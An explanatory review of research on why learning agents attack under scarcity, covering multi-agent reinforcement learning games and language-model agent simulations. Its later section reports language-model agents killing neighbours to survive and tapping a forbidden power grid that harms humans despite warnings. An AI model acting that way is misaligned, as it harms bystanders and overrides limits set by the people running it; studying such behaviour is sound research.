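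Dyson-Hudson and Smith applied this reasoning to human foragers in 1978. Dense, predictable food takes less effort to defend because the defender has less ground to cover and can rely on finding something there. Territoriality should therefore be strongest where food is plentiful and predictable, which is nearly the opposite of the idea that scarcity leads to attack. The evidence on people is mixed. Cashdan (1983), in *Territoriality Among Human Foragers*, compared four Bushman groups and found the most territorial ones where resources were sparsest and most variable. Parker, Parker and Codding (2019), in *When to defend?*, also argue that defendability alone leaves some cases unexplained, and add the profitability of a resource to the model.

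In principle, territorial defence could rise steadily with scarcity, fall steadily, or peak at intermediate scarcity, as in the theory behind the hummingbird study. The result depends on whether scarcity mainly increases competition for apples or mainly spreads them out.

The matched maps in the commons game fit Brown's argument well, because easier exclusion led to greater inequality with the same layout of apples. The lone armed agent fits it too, because it held a small area and left most of the map to the others. The move from peace to conflict during training is weaker evidence, because scarcity, skill at tagging and the behaviour of rivals all changed together, and the agents caused the scarcity themselves. A proper test would vary the supply of apples separately on maps with and without defensible entrances. On Brown's account, scarcity should barely increase guarding where an agent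 can't keep others out with reasonable effort.

An agent may also do best to let some food go. Anthropologists call it "tolerated theft" when those with plenty let others take some because it isn't worth defending. Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report something similar in a game where agents cannot attack or steal directly. Four agents gather two kinds of food, fruit and greens, by day and meet around a campfire at night. An agent earns 1 point at each step if it eats both kinds and 0.1 if it eats only one, so agents learn to trade by dropping half a unit and swapping places.

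In one trial, an agent with greens regularly dropped some for a third agent before trading with its partner. When the researchers took control of the giver and withheld the food, the third agent got in the way by moving into the squares that the traders needed. The researchers estimate that a completed swap is worth about 4.5 points more than no swap, while losing half a unit for nothing lowers the score by about 0.5 points. The giver therefore lost little by dropping food to keep the third agent away.

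This supports the general logic of defendability but is weaker evidence about the use of beams. The giver couldn't have driven the third agent off by force, so defence would only have meant missing a trade. The exchange also resembles extortion as much as theft. It was uncommon, appearing in one of five trials with equal supplies of the two foods and in three of ten with unequal supplies. In the commons game, a well-aimed shot keeps an intruder away for 25 steps, so an agent may often lose less by shooting than by giving up apples.

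### Punishment that looks like exclusion

Agents may also attack others for taking too much, without wanting their picking spots. Hughes and colleagues studied this in Harvest, a five-agent version of the commons game. Their beam takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter, but it doesn't remove the target, which can go on picking in the same place.

Ordinary self-interested agents failed to sustain the apples. The researchers then gave some agents an additional penalty for falling behind others. Leaving out a separate term for getting ahead, which they studied in other agents, such an agent learns from the adjusted reward

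uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0).

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward at that step, eᵢ and eⱼ are running totals of recent rewards for the agent and for each other agent, N is the number of agents, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With five agents and α at 5, a value that worked well, an agent 4 points behind one neighbour loses 5 points at every step. If it fires a fine at that neighbour, it loses 1 point but removes the neighbour's lead, so it is better off firing.

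One agent of this kind among five was enough to produce sustainable harvesting. It fined those that overpicked, and they learned to pick less. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty for falling behind. Protecting the commons this way also meant losing large amounts of reward to fines.

Hughes and colleagues describe this as policing, and its effect on the apples supports the description. But the agent's adjusted reward penalises it for falling behind and contains no term for the health of the stock, so it could also have reason to fine a neighbour that was merely lucky. This is clearer in a smaller experiment, where two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button to destroy the richer one's remaining apples. Pressing it gained the poorer agent no apples, and there was no shared stock to protect.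 Agents with the penalty for falling behind still pressed the button, while ordinary self-interested agents did not.

Punishment and exclusion are much harder to tell apart when agents have a removal beam, because a time-out both stops the target from harvesting and clears it from the patch. In principle, a punisher should respond to how much its target has taken, whereas a territorial agent should respond to where the target is, regardless of how much it has taken. But the agents that have taken the most will often be standing in the best patches, so a punisher and a territorial agent would often attack the same targets.

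### Guarding a patch and seizing it

Even without punishment, an agent can use the same shot to guard a patch or seize it. Suppose a background agent in Commons Harvest Closed enters a room, tags the focal agent inside and takes its place. When the focal agent comes back down the corridor, the background agent tags it again. The background agent took the room with its first hit and defended it with its second, but a record of who fired, at whom and at what range might look the same for both. If the focal agent fires first on its return, it may appear to be recovering its own room or invading another agent's, depending on when the observer started watching. Apples are not marked by owner, whereas the resources in Melting Pot's Territory substrates take the colour of the agent that claims them.

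An agent that can keep others out has the same reason to pick slowly and let the patch regrow, whether it held the room from the start or took it by force. So the way the winner harvests after an attack also doesn't show whether it was guarding the patch or raiding it.

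## The case that attacks spread through insecurity between neighbours

An agent that would do best to stay on its own land may still attack its neighbours if they are likely to attack it. On this view, attacks spread as in a spiral failure, because each attack puts nearby agents in more danger.

The Territory substrates of Melting Pot come closest to this situation, because agents earn points by holding land next to other agents. Leibo and colleagues included two Territory maps, Open and Rooms, in the first version of the suite in 2021. Agapiou and colleagues revised the rules in 2022 and added a third map, Inside Out. The designers explain in their notes how one attack could set off others, but the published results are almost entirely agents' scores, so the case rests more on argument than on observed attacks.

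### How agents claim and lose land

The land consists of walls. Each agent has its own colour and claims a wall by painting it, either by touching it or flinging paint up to two squares ahead. Wet paint earns nothing. If nobody paints over it for 25 steps, it dries to a brighter shade and the wall becomes active. An active wall earns its owner points at random, averaging 0.01 per step.

Agents can also fire a beam. Two hits destroy a wall permanently and leave a gap that any agent can walk through. Two hits also remove an agent for the rest of the episode, and all its walls become unclaimed again. Under the 2021 rules, one hit removed an agent, and a wall took 100 steps to become active.

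With the discount factor again at 0.99, and ignoring the end of the episode, an active wall that its owner never loses is worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 point now. A newly painted wall is worth 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78 points, because the paint has to dry first. Under the 2021 rules, a newly painted wall was worth about 0.37 points.

An agent gains the same amount from painting a neighbour's wall as from painting an unclaimed one, so it has no reason to paint over a neighbour's wall while it can reach an unclaimed one just as easily.

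Guarding also reduces an agent's earnings less than it does in Gathering, where an agent on guard isn't picking apples. An active wall earns points wherever its owner stands, so an agent that has painted everything within reach can guard its borders without earning less.

### Three ways to start

In Rooms, nine agents start in separate rooms, so the territory is divided peacefully from the first step and each agent only has to stay where it is. An agent can invade by shooting through a wall, but this destroys a source of points.

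In Open, nine agents start close together in an empty space away from any wall, and some parts of the map have more walls than others. The agents have to divide the land while racing for it. An agent that fires at the start may be removing a competitor or a possible attacker. It can't be defending land, because nobody has any yet.

In Inside Out, five agents start around the edge of a maze of walls and meet one another as they paint their way inwards. The maze is different in every episode, so agents can't learn fixed borders. Agapiou and colleagues write that agents need to reach tacit agreements about borders quickly to score well.

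Jervis argued in 1978 that insecurity does more harm when neighbours can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A broken wall in Rooms is a clear sign of invasion, but in Inside Out two agents may approach the same unclaimed wall with no established border between them. If misread intentions cause attacks, fighting should be more common in Inside Out than in Rooms. Neither Melting Pot report gives the attack rates needed to test this, and the maps also differ in the number of agents and the layout of the walls.

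### How one invasion in Rooms could spread

In both 2021 and 2022, the designers described how a single greedy agent could start a wider conflict. Suppose agent A breaks into B's room. A may gain a lot of land, but its own room is now empty. C, on the other side of A's room, can gain by moving in. That leaves C's room empty, which gives D the same opportunity. Every break-in also destroys walls, so the agents fight over a shrinking amount of land.

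They also describe a cascade that starts without such an invasion. If one of the nine agents does nothing, a neighbour may take over its room and end up with more land than it can guard. Other neighbours may then invade.

Leibo and colleagues write that such a conflict can "spiral out of control", but their account doesn't match the spiral model. C moves into A's room because A has left it undefended, so the cascade looks more like a series of deterrence failures. C can gain from the invasion without fearing A, so it is opportunistic predation. Only B, which faces an intruder in its own room, clearly has a defensive reason to fire.

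Some invented numbers show what a cascade driven by insecurity would look like. Suppose each owner has a greed of −2, because breaking in costs time and walls, and a fear of 6. If p is the probability that its neighbour attacks, the expected gain from attacking is

(1 − p) × (−2) + p × 6 = 8p − 2,

which is positive when p is above one quarter. At p = 0.1, the owner does better to stay at home. If a break-in elsewhere raises p to 0.3, the owner does better to attack, and its attack may raise p for the next owner. Nobody in this chain would gain by attacking a harmless neighbour.

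Now suppose that greed is still −2 when the neighbour is at home but rises to 3 when it leaves. An empty room is then worth invading even when p is zero. A recording could show the same sequence of broken walls in both cases.

### Why opportunism can make owners insecure

Opportunism by some agents can give others a reason to attack defensively. If C invades whenever a neighbour is weak or absent, the owners around C are in danger even if they have nothing to gain from C's land. They may do better to guard their borders or to shoot C first. Shooting C first would be defensive escalation. One cascade could therefore include both opportunists invading empty rooms and owners shooting from occupied rooms to protect their land.

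As in Gathering, a learned habit would be enough to produce this behaviour. An agent that often lost its room after a nearby break-in could learn to fire whenever it saw a break-in. The Melting Pot agents' networks also include a memory, so the agents can respond to a break-in from earlier in the episode.

This argument explains guarding better than striking first. A guard keeps its walls intact and loses little income, whereas an owner that leaves to attack exposes its own room. Removing a neighbour frees that neighbour's walls, so a strike made for safety can also be profitable. Guarding may not be safe enough, though. An agent sees nine squares ahead and five to each side but only one behind, so an intruder can break through a wall the agent isn't watching.

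In their 2021 notes on Open, the designers suggest removing an outsider early in the episode because it claims so much land, even though it rarely fires. This supports the idea that striking first can benefit the attacker, but the benefit comes partly from getting rid of a competitor.

There is also some evidence that aggression can spread between agents during training. To produce aggressive opponents for their tests, the designers trained ordinary agents alongside others that received a bonus for hitting targets with the beam. The ordinary agents got no bonus but became aggressive too. However, they learned to invade neighbours and claim their walls, so they may have been exploiting a violent environment as much as protecting themselves from it.

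### Painting across a shared wall

An agent can also trespass without using the beam. Suppose two agents stand on opposite sides of a wall two squares thick. Paint travels two squares, so either can colour both layers with a single throw, including the layer next to its neighbour. Agapiou and colleagues say the neighbour might reasonably see this as "somewhat aggressive", though less aggressive than firing the beam.

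The throw is ambiguous. The painter may be trying to take the far layer, may have coloured it while claiming its own side, or may be reclaiming a layer that the neighbour painted over earlier. The rules don't assign either layer to anyone, so two agents that would both settle for half the wall may still have learned different borders.

The payoffs show how such a dispute could escalate. Each newly painted layer is worth about 0.78 points, so each agent gets that much if both keep to their own side. If one agent paints both layers and the other accepts it, the first gets about 1.56 points and the other gets none. If both keep repainting both layers before the paint can dry, neither gets any points.

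Greed is therefore 0.78 and fear is 0, before counting the time spent. Repainting stops the neighbour from earning but doesn't restore the agent's own income unless the neighbour gives up. Otherwise, the agent can end the dispute only by leaving the wall to its neighbour or by using the beam to destroy the wall or remove the neighbour. So a trespass worth less than a point could lead the agent to fire the beam.

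The neighbour may be able to undo the trespass peacefully, because paint takes 25 steps to dry and earns the trespasser nothing until then. Wet paint is duller, so the neighbour can notice it and paint over it in time. Neither Melting Pot report says how often agents paint across borders or how their neighbours respond, so the reaction the designers describe is plausible but undocumented.

### What trained agents earned

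The most detailed results come from Leibo and colleagues (2021), who trained agents with the learning algorithms A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. For each algorithm, they trained one population on individual rewards and another on rewards shared equally across the group. The table gives the average points per tested agent in Rooms.

| Training method | Nine agents trained together | Eight agents and one aggressive outsider | One agent among eight aggressive outsiders | Nine copies of one agent |
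|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 236.3 | 186.4 | 27.3 | 230.2 |
| A3C, shared reward | 199.4 | 160.4 | 12.9 | 189.8 |
| OPRE | 220.3 | 158.0 | 6.2 | 192.6 |
| OPRE, shared reward | 112.2 | 70.6 | 15.3 | 134.6 |
| V-MPO | 54.4 | 128.0 | 5.7 | 56.0 |
| V-MPO, shared reward | 233.3 | 161.5 | 4.3 | 220.6 |
| Random actions | 10.4 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 10.2 |

Under the 2021 rules, a wall painted on the first step of a 1,000-step episode earned about 9 points. The A3C agents' 236 points are therefore what each agent would earn by holding about 26 walls throughout. This suggests that they didn't destroy much of the land, but it doesn't prove that they were peaceful, because the average could still have been high if some agents had removed others early and repainted their walls.

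Adding one aggressive outsider lowered the average by 20 to 37 per cent in five of the six populations. If the outsider had ruined one of the eight other agents and left the rest alone, the average would have fallen by 12.5 per cent. The damage therefore probably reached more than one neighbour. A cascade would explain this, but so would an outsider that went from room to room by itself.

The sixth population, V-MPO agents trained on individual rewards, earned more when an aggressive outsider replaced one of them (128.0 points) than they did among themselves (54.4). They may have harmed one another more than the outsider did. But the researchers trained each population only once per map, so the result could also be due to chance.

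The test with nine copies was meant to expose excessive aggression, because the designers expected aggressive agents to score very badly against copies of themselves. Most populations scored about as well as before, so there was no sign that a few aggressive agents had been exploiting peaceful ones. The result is less informative about populations in which all the agents were aggressive, because their scores would have been low from the start.

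Agents placed alone among eight aggressive outsiders did badly, but an agent that the researchers trained for this test earned 273.4 points, more than any population earned among its own members. For this test, the designers advise invading after a battle and claiming the land of agents that have been removed. The high score fits that strategy, which would mean the agent acted out of opportunism rather than fear of its neighbours, but the researchers don't report how it earned its points.

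Points are a poor measure of violence, as the results from Open show. The outsider there seldom fired, but it painted a lot of land and lowered the average score by 27 to 35 per cent in the three populations trained on individual rewards. The A3C agents lost a larger share of their points to this outsider than to the aggressive one in Rooms. Comparing the two maps directly is also risky, because even agents acting at random earned about twice as much in Rooms.

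In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues trained three populations per algorithm on each map and again reported points rather than attacks. In Inside Out, an agent trained specifically to face four aggressive neighbours did no better than one acting at random. In Rooms, when all eight neighbours were inactive, most trained agents did better than random but some did worse. The designers expected a capable agent to profit from inactive neighbours, so some of the agents evidently missed the kind of opportunity on which the cascade depends.

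Scores in Inside Out also vary widely, which is why Vargas, Kastel and colleagues chose the map to test a learning system that monitors its own performance (in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). Their basic agents earned 63.5 points in training, and their self-monitoring agents earned 76.5. The best earlier baseline they list scored 80.3, with a spread of 48.0. Border fights in some episodes could produce such a spread, but so could differences between mazes or training runs.

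### What the Melting Pot contest adds

A public contest in 2023 tested many more agents in Territory. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' report, describes the contest's aim as measuring how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, lists four substrates. Rooms is the only Territory map among them, so the contest provides no evidence about Open or Inside Out.

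The available analysis doesn't isolate Rooms either. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied entries from 23 teams across 51 test scenarios from the whole contest. They scaled scores so that 1 matched the best earlier baseline, and the average was about 1.2. But an entry could have reached that average by doing well in the other three substrates.

Tešić and colleagues estimated how likely each entry was to have social abilities such as reciprocity and forgiveness, using the organisers' labels for the abilities each scenario required. The highest-scoring entries did particularly well in scenarios that required none of these abilities. The labels describe scenarios rather than what agents did, so the analysis can't show whether force played a part. The labels for sanctioning and teaching also applied to exactly the same scenarios, so their effects can't be separated.

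The winning entry used hand-written rules for each substrate. Its success may show which tactics work in the contest, but not whether learning agents become aggressive because of insecurity.

No published study of the Territory maps appears to have recorded who attacked first. The data would be easy to collect, because Melting Pot's software already registers an event whenever one agent hits another, and the designers used such events to train their background agents. Researchers who also logged positions and broken walls could tell whether an owner was in its own territory when its neighbour broke in, and whether that neighbour had already been attacked.

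## The case that attack rates reflect what is easy to learn

Two groups of agents with the same apples and rules can attack at different rates because one group has learned to aim and the other hasn't. On this view, a difference in aggression may come from skill or training, even when both groups have the same things to gain and fear. The original evidence is the third experiment that Leibo and colleagues ran in 2017, in which they changed the learners.

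### Changing the learners

The researchers varied the size of each agent's network, how steeply it discounted future rewards, and how much past experience it stored. A deep Q-network learns from random samples of its stored steps, and new steps replace the oldest. The default store held 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes, and the larger one held a million steps.

They made the same changes in Wolfpack, their other game, where two wolves chase one prey and defecting means hunting alone. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance earns a reward, and the reward is higher if both are there. The idea is that two wolves can guard a carcass from scavengers better than one.

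| Change to the agents | Attacks in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More | Less |
| Less discounting of future rewards | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Less |

Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of network size by how hard each behavior is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to line up with a moving target. Attack is therefore the harder skill, and a larger network has more capacity to learn it. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because a lone wolf only has to reach the prey, while a cooperative wolf has to find its partner first, or find the prey and wait for its partner to arrive.

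The contrast between the games is the strongest part of this evidence, because if larger networks simply made agents more selfish, lone hunting should have increased too. A payoff matrix can't predict the difference either, because both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas and the matrix leaves out how hard each policy is to learn.

The researchers explain the effect of stored experience by saying that extra practice improves an agent's dodging more than its aim. In Wolfpack, they suggest that this practice gives the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

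A more recent experiment casts some doubt on the dodging explanation. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 900 agents to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. Cooperating and defecting were single actions, so neither took any skill, and there was nothing to dodge. With greed and fear both fixed at 0.25, a larger store still led to more cooperation, at least when the agents explored little during training. A larger store may therefore favour peace for some reason other than dodging.

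Larger networks also led to more cooperation in that experiment when exploration was low. This is the opposite of the Gathering result and fits the idea that larger networks raised attack rates there because aiming is hard. But all 900 agents shared one network, whereas the agents in Gathering learned independently, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

Weng and Lee also found that more random exploration during training reduced cooperation, even though they tested every population with the same low level of randomness. The way agents are trained can therefore change how often they defect, even when the payoffs stay the same. Differences in exploration can't explain the effect of scarcity in Gathering, however, if every setting used the same exploration schedule, as the 2017 report implies.

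### How skill changes greed and fear

Skill and motive are harder to separate than this suggests, because an agent gains from attacking only if it can hit its target. The invented patch used earlier to illustrate scarcity shows how much this matters. Two agents share 200 apples per episode, and each removal gives the shooter 40 steps alone. Suppose an attacker needs k steps to land two hits, and picks nothing during that time. With a peaceful rival it collects 8,000 / (k + 40) apples in an episode, compared with 100 if it stays peaceful. If both agents aim equally well, greed and fear come out the same:

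greed = fear = 100 × (40 − k) / (40 + k).

Both are 60 at k = 10, the figure used before, zero at k = 40, and −20 at k = 60. Accurate agents therefore have two reasons to attack on this patch, while clumsy agents have none. A larger network would lower k, and a rival that dodges well would raise it.

The formula also shows why attack rates can't reveal motive, even when skill explains them. Better aim makes an agent a more effective predator, but if its rival's aim has also improved, the rival is more dangerous. Agents could fire more after a change of network for either reason.

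Discounting affects the payoffs even more directly. Leibo and colleagues suggest that patient agents attack more because tagging is rewarded only later, through the apples an agent picks while its rival is away. On the invented patch with k at 10, a round of attack lasts 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, those steps are worth about 6.0 points to an attacker with a peaceful rival and 3.9 to a peaceful agent. With a factor of 0.9, the attacker gets about 0.7 and the peaceful agent 1.0. Attack becomes worthwhile at a factor of roughly 0.94.

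An impatient agent may not attack its rival because attacking is worth less to it, even if it can aim well. Delay also makes attack harder to learn, because it takes many updates for the value of the later apples to propagate back to the decision to fire. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

In Wolfpack, patient wolves hunted alone more often than impatient ones. This result is more puzzling, because waiting for a partner also delays a reward, so patience might have led them to hunt together more. Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of patience only for Gathering.

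Scarcity could make aiming easier to learn. When apples grow back slowly, agents may spend more time waiting near the same few spots. There they may have less to lose by practising, and rivals may be easier to hit. Part of the rise in attack under scarcity could then come from practice. Researchers could check this by teaching all the agents to aim before varying the supply of apples.

### What an agent without memory can retaliate for

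An agent's design also limits what its attacks can respond to. The agents in Gathering chose each action from their current view alone, with nothing carried over from earlier steps. Their default network had just two layers of 32 units each.

Suppose a rival tags one of these agents, which later returns and finds the rival picking apples. If the agent's view is the same as it would have been had the rival never fired, it values its actions the same way. It may well fire, and an observer might call that revenge, but it would have been just as likely to fire at an innocent rival in the same position. The alternating tags that Leibo and colleagues describe between two aggressive agents don't require memory either, since each agent only has to fire when it sees a good shot.

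A past attack can still affect such an agent in two ways. It may leave something in view, such as a rival still lined up for another shot. Or, if attacks happen often enough over many episodes, training may change the network so that the agent fires more readily at any rival. The agent doesn't remember a particular attack in either case, so calling its shot a reprisal is misleading unless the earlier attack left a visible trace. The agents can still act defensively, but mostly by firing before a likely attack.

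The agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* used the same kind of network. Each also saw itself in blue and all its opponents in red, so even with a memory, an agent that lost sight of its attacker could not have picked it out by colour among the other eleven.

Agapiou and colleagues gave all the Melting Pot baselines an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory that carries information from one step to the next. They trained it on stretches of 100 steps, so retaliation soon after an attack should be easier to learn than retaliation hundreds of steps later. The Territory rules also limit retaliation, because an agent that takes two hits is out for the rest of the episode. An agent can retaliate only for something it survives, such as a single hit or a broken wall.

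In Allelopathic Harvest, another Melting Pot game, an attack leaves a visible mark on the victim. Sixteen players grow and eat berries. A player hit by the beam freezes for 25 steps and carries a mark that fades if nobody hits that player again within 50 steps. Even an agent without memory could respond to the mark, but the mark doesn't show who fired.

Having memory doesn't make an agent likely to retaliate, though it makes retaliation possible. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, does very well in tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, point out that it doesn't carry over easily to games where cooperation is spread over time and space. They designed a learning algorithm to produce reciprocal behaviour, and its agents responded strongly to what others did. An ordinary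 agent with an LSTM has no such built-in tendency, so we would need separate evidence that Melting Pot agents retaliate.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) gives an example with language-model agents. In a two-player game of trust, agents that could see the last 80 rounds defected against partners that could see only the last two and kept trying to cooperate. The paper calls the first group "grudge-holders". They may well have been responding to earlier defections, but an agent could also learn from a long record of play that its partner is easy to exploit.

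### Programs that kept their combat code

The language models in Gallego's study revised their Gathering programs up to three times, guided by either average reward alone or average reward plus social measures such as equality and peace. The table gives the average number of apples the whole group collected per step.

| Feedback between drafts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (first draft only) | 1.85 | 3.71 |
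| Average reward only | 3.47 | 4.58 |
| Average reward and social measures | 3.53 | 4.59 |

The map had about 120 places for apples, and each apple took 25 steps to grow back, so a group could sustain at most about 4.8 apples per step. Gemini's revised programs came close to that limit under either kind of feedback. Claude's scores with social measures ranged from 1.60 to 4.58, so its small average advantage means little.

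The peaceful programs written with the social measures redrew their territories at each step and gave every square to the agent that could reach it first, taking walls into account. Each agent went to the nearest apple in its own area. If there was none, it waited beside a spot where one would grow back, and it looked elsewhere only as a last resort.

With reward-only feedback, the model also divided the map, this time into fixed vertical strips, but added several combat routines. An agent fired at any opponent directly ahead that was one hit from removal, and turned to get such a shot. It chased wounded opponents up to eight squares away and took a first shot at any opponent within two squares. It fled if it was under threat and one hit from removal. Gallego considers these routines a waste of actions.

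Ten copies of one program gain nothing on average by taking apples from each other, so predation had no lasting benefit that could make the model more likely to use it in the next draft. This is a reason not to read hostility or fear into the code.

The fighting can't have been revenge for a particular attack either. The agents could only use the current state of the game to choose their actions, and that state included how many hits each agent had taken but not which agent had made them.

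More likely, the model wrote combat code because the game had a beam, and the feedback gave it little reason to remove the code. For Gemini, the gap between the two kinds of feedback was 0.01 apples per step, or about 10 of the roughly 4,600 apples in an episode. Combat that lost so few apples could easily remain in the code after three revisions. It resembles a habit left over from training, though it probably came from the language model's earlier training on text.

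Avoiding attacks wasn't enough to produce a high score. A hand-written program that went to the nearest apple and never fired collected only 1.29 apples per step, partly because its copies could all head for the same apple. Scores in this study therefore reflect how well the agents divided the work and are poor evidence of how much they fought.

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego's follow-up, a second AI system rewrote the instructions and tools that the language model used. For Gathering, it added advice that agents playing against copies of themselves should never fire. With four agents, the average for programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.03 apples per step to 2.52. The game's payoffs hadn't changed, so the improvement came from better instructions and tools. Gallego leaves matches between different programs for future work, so it isn't clear whether the combat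 routines would have helped against a peaceful program.

### Why learning still needs a payoff

Agents learn to attack only if attacking brings more reward, so difficulty can explain only why they fail to learn an attack that would benefit them. Even patient agents didn't learn to attack in the richest settings of Gathering. On the invented patch with 400 apples, better aim wouldn't help, because an attacker with a peaceful rival collects 8,000 / (k + 40), which for any k above zero is less than the 200 it would collect in peace.

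The commons game supports the same conclusion. Its agents stopped tagging early in training, when they gained nothing from it, and resumed once apples ran short. Their networks stayed the same size throughout. Their aim may have improved in the meantime, but training gave them little reward for improving it until tagging brought them more apples.

Agents that don't attack each other may therefore have nothing to gain from attacking, or they may not have learned to attack well enough to gain from it. Comparing settings with abundant and scarce resources is more informative if the agents can already aim equally well in both.

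## What language-model agents do and say under scarcity

Language-model agents usually attack by naming a target. They don't have to learn to aim, so differences in their attack rates can't come from differences in aim. They also write about their choices in ordinary language, and many experimenters ask them for a reason with every move. If those reasons were reliable, an observer could tell from them whether an agent attacked for gain or in defence.

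### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami tested language-model agents under scarcity on a 30 by 30 grid in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gains 50 by stepping onto an energy source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also give energy to nearby agents, or kill one and take its energy. The prompt describes these rules but doesn't tell the agent to survive.

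The scarcity test placed two agents side by side, each with 20 units of energy, on a grid with no energy sources. The table shows the share of trials in which agents attacked or shared energy, first with the standard prompt and then with an extra sentence calling the situation a game.

| Model | Attacks, standard prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt | Sharing, standard prompt | Sharing, "game" prompt |
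|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

The model versions date from October 2024 to May 2025, so these rates say little about the models of late 2026.

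The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but the figures fit six per cell, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. Claude Sonnet 4 made an average of 0.333 gifts with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is what six trials produce if one contains two gifts and the rest contain none. GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five trials out of six, and each Gemini model in three. The zero attack rates are weak evidence too, because a model that attacked a quarter of the time would still have an 18 per cent chance of not attacking in six trials.

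The test also has no matching condition with plenty of food. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked occasionally in larger simulations with food and up to 60 agents, but the number of agents and the length of the simulation also differed. So these results don't show how much of GPT-4o's 83.3 per cent was due to scarcity.

### Why the test mixes survival, gain and defence

An agent that stands still can live for about 20 steps on 20 units of energy. If it kills its neighbour at the start and takes all the neighbour's energy, it can live for about 40. If the neighbour kills it first, it gets no more steps.

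An agent therefore gains by attacking even a harmless neighbour, which makes the attack opportunistic predation. Attacking also removes the only agent that could kill the attacker, so a frightened agent has a reason to attack too. And because the stolen energy also keeps the attacker alive, an attack looks the same whether the agent wants gain or survival. With no food to gather, an agent can't show that it would have preferred to get energy peacefully.

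The agents' own explanations only partly separate these motives. One agent wrote that its energy was critically low and its neighbour hadn't answered a message, so it might have to attack to get energy. It then announced, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." Neither statement suggests that the neighbour was a threat. Another agent seemed to be retaliating, since it wrote that its neighbour had already attacked it. But it also mentioned its low energy and the lack of food, and its message to the neighbour gave only low energy as the reason.

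The second explanation has another problem. Under the rules, an attack kills its target, so a victim shouldn't have been alive to retaliate. Either the first attack failed or the agent was wrong about it. Each agent's prompt lists the agents that have attacked it, so the researchers could have checked, but they don't report doing so.

Another of their experiments suggests that the attacks don't come from a single survival drive. They told agents to fetch treasure beyond a strip of lethal poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half of the two-agent trials, followed the instruction every time. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had never attacked, followed it in only a third of trials. GPT-4o was both the most aggressive model and among the least willing to enter the poison, but across the eight models, those that attacked more were not generally those that avoided the poison more.

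### Changing the level of scarcity

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied scarcity directly by changing the fixed amount of food that agents had to give up every turn. Sixteen agents gathered food on a small grid, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already an old model by then. When they had to give up 2 units per turn, the agents attacked 76 times in one run and 85 in another. When they had to give up 7, they attacked only 19 times.

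The number of attacks fell mostly because agents died. The harshest game lasted 20 turns instead of 60, and the agents took 201 actions instead of about 650. As a share of all actions, attacks fell only from about 12 or 13 per cent to 9.5 per cent. The harshest level was run only once, so a difference that small could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives no clear sign that scarcity made these agents more or less aggressive.

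Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, came closer to separating need from gain. Four copies of a model each had to keep their power supply above zero for 13 turns, using 1 unit per turn. They could draw power from a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid that gave them 10 units at a time. The prompt included a warning that the grid powered hospitals and homes and that tapping it harmed humans.

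In the scarce condition, all four agents could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. In the two richer conditions, the agents started with enough power to last the whole game, so they didn't need to harm the humans to survive. The humans couldn't strike back, so harming them was never defensive.

Five of the eleven models, all from 2024 or 2025, changed how often they tapped the grid as resources changed. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it 31.3 times per game in the scarce condition and 19.7 times in the richest. Scarcity made the harm more frequent, but most of it would probably have happened without scarcity. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid in any condition. Some models will therefore take resources they don't need at others' expense, though the victims here were bystanders rather than rivals for the same supply.

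Agents could live fairly easily by peaceful means in an earlier simulation, described in *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), although its designers call it scarce. Each of the nine GPT-3.5 agents started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, ate 1 unit of food a day, and could farm, trade or rob. A day of farming produced food equal to the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land yielded 5 units of food on average.

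At first, robbery made up 39.1 per cent of actions. An agent that gave in to a robber became its permanent subordinate in exchange for protection, and eventually all the agents came under a single ruler. Robbery then fell to 3.7 per cent, on average across 85 runs.

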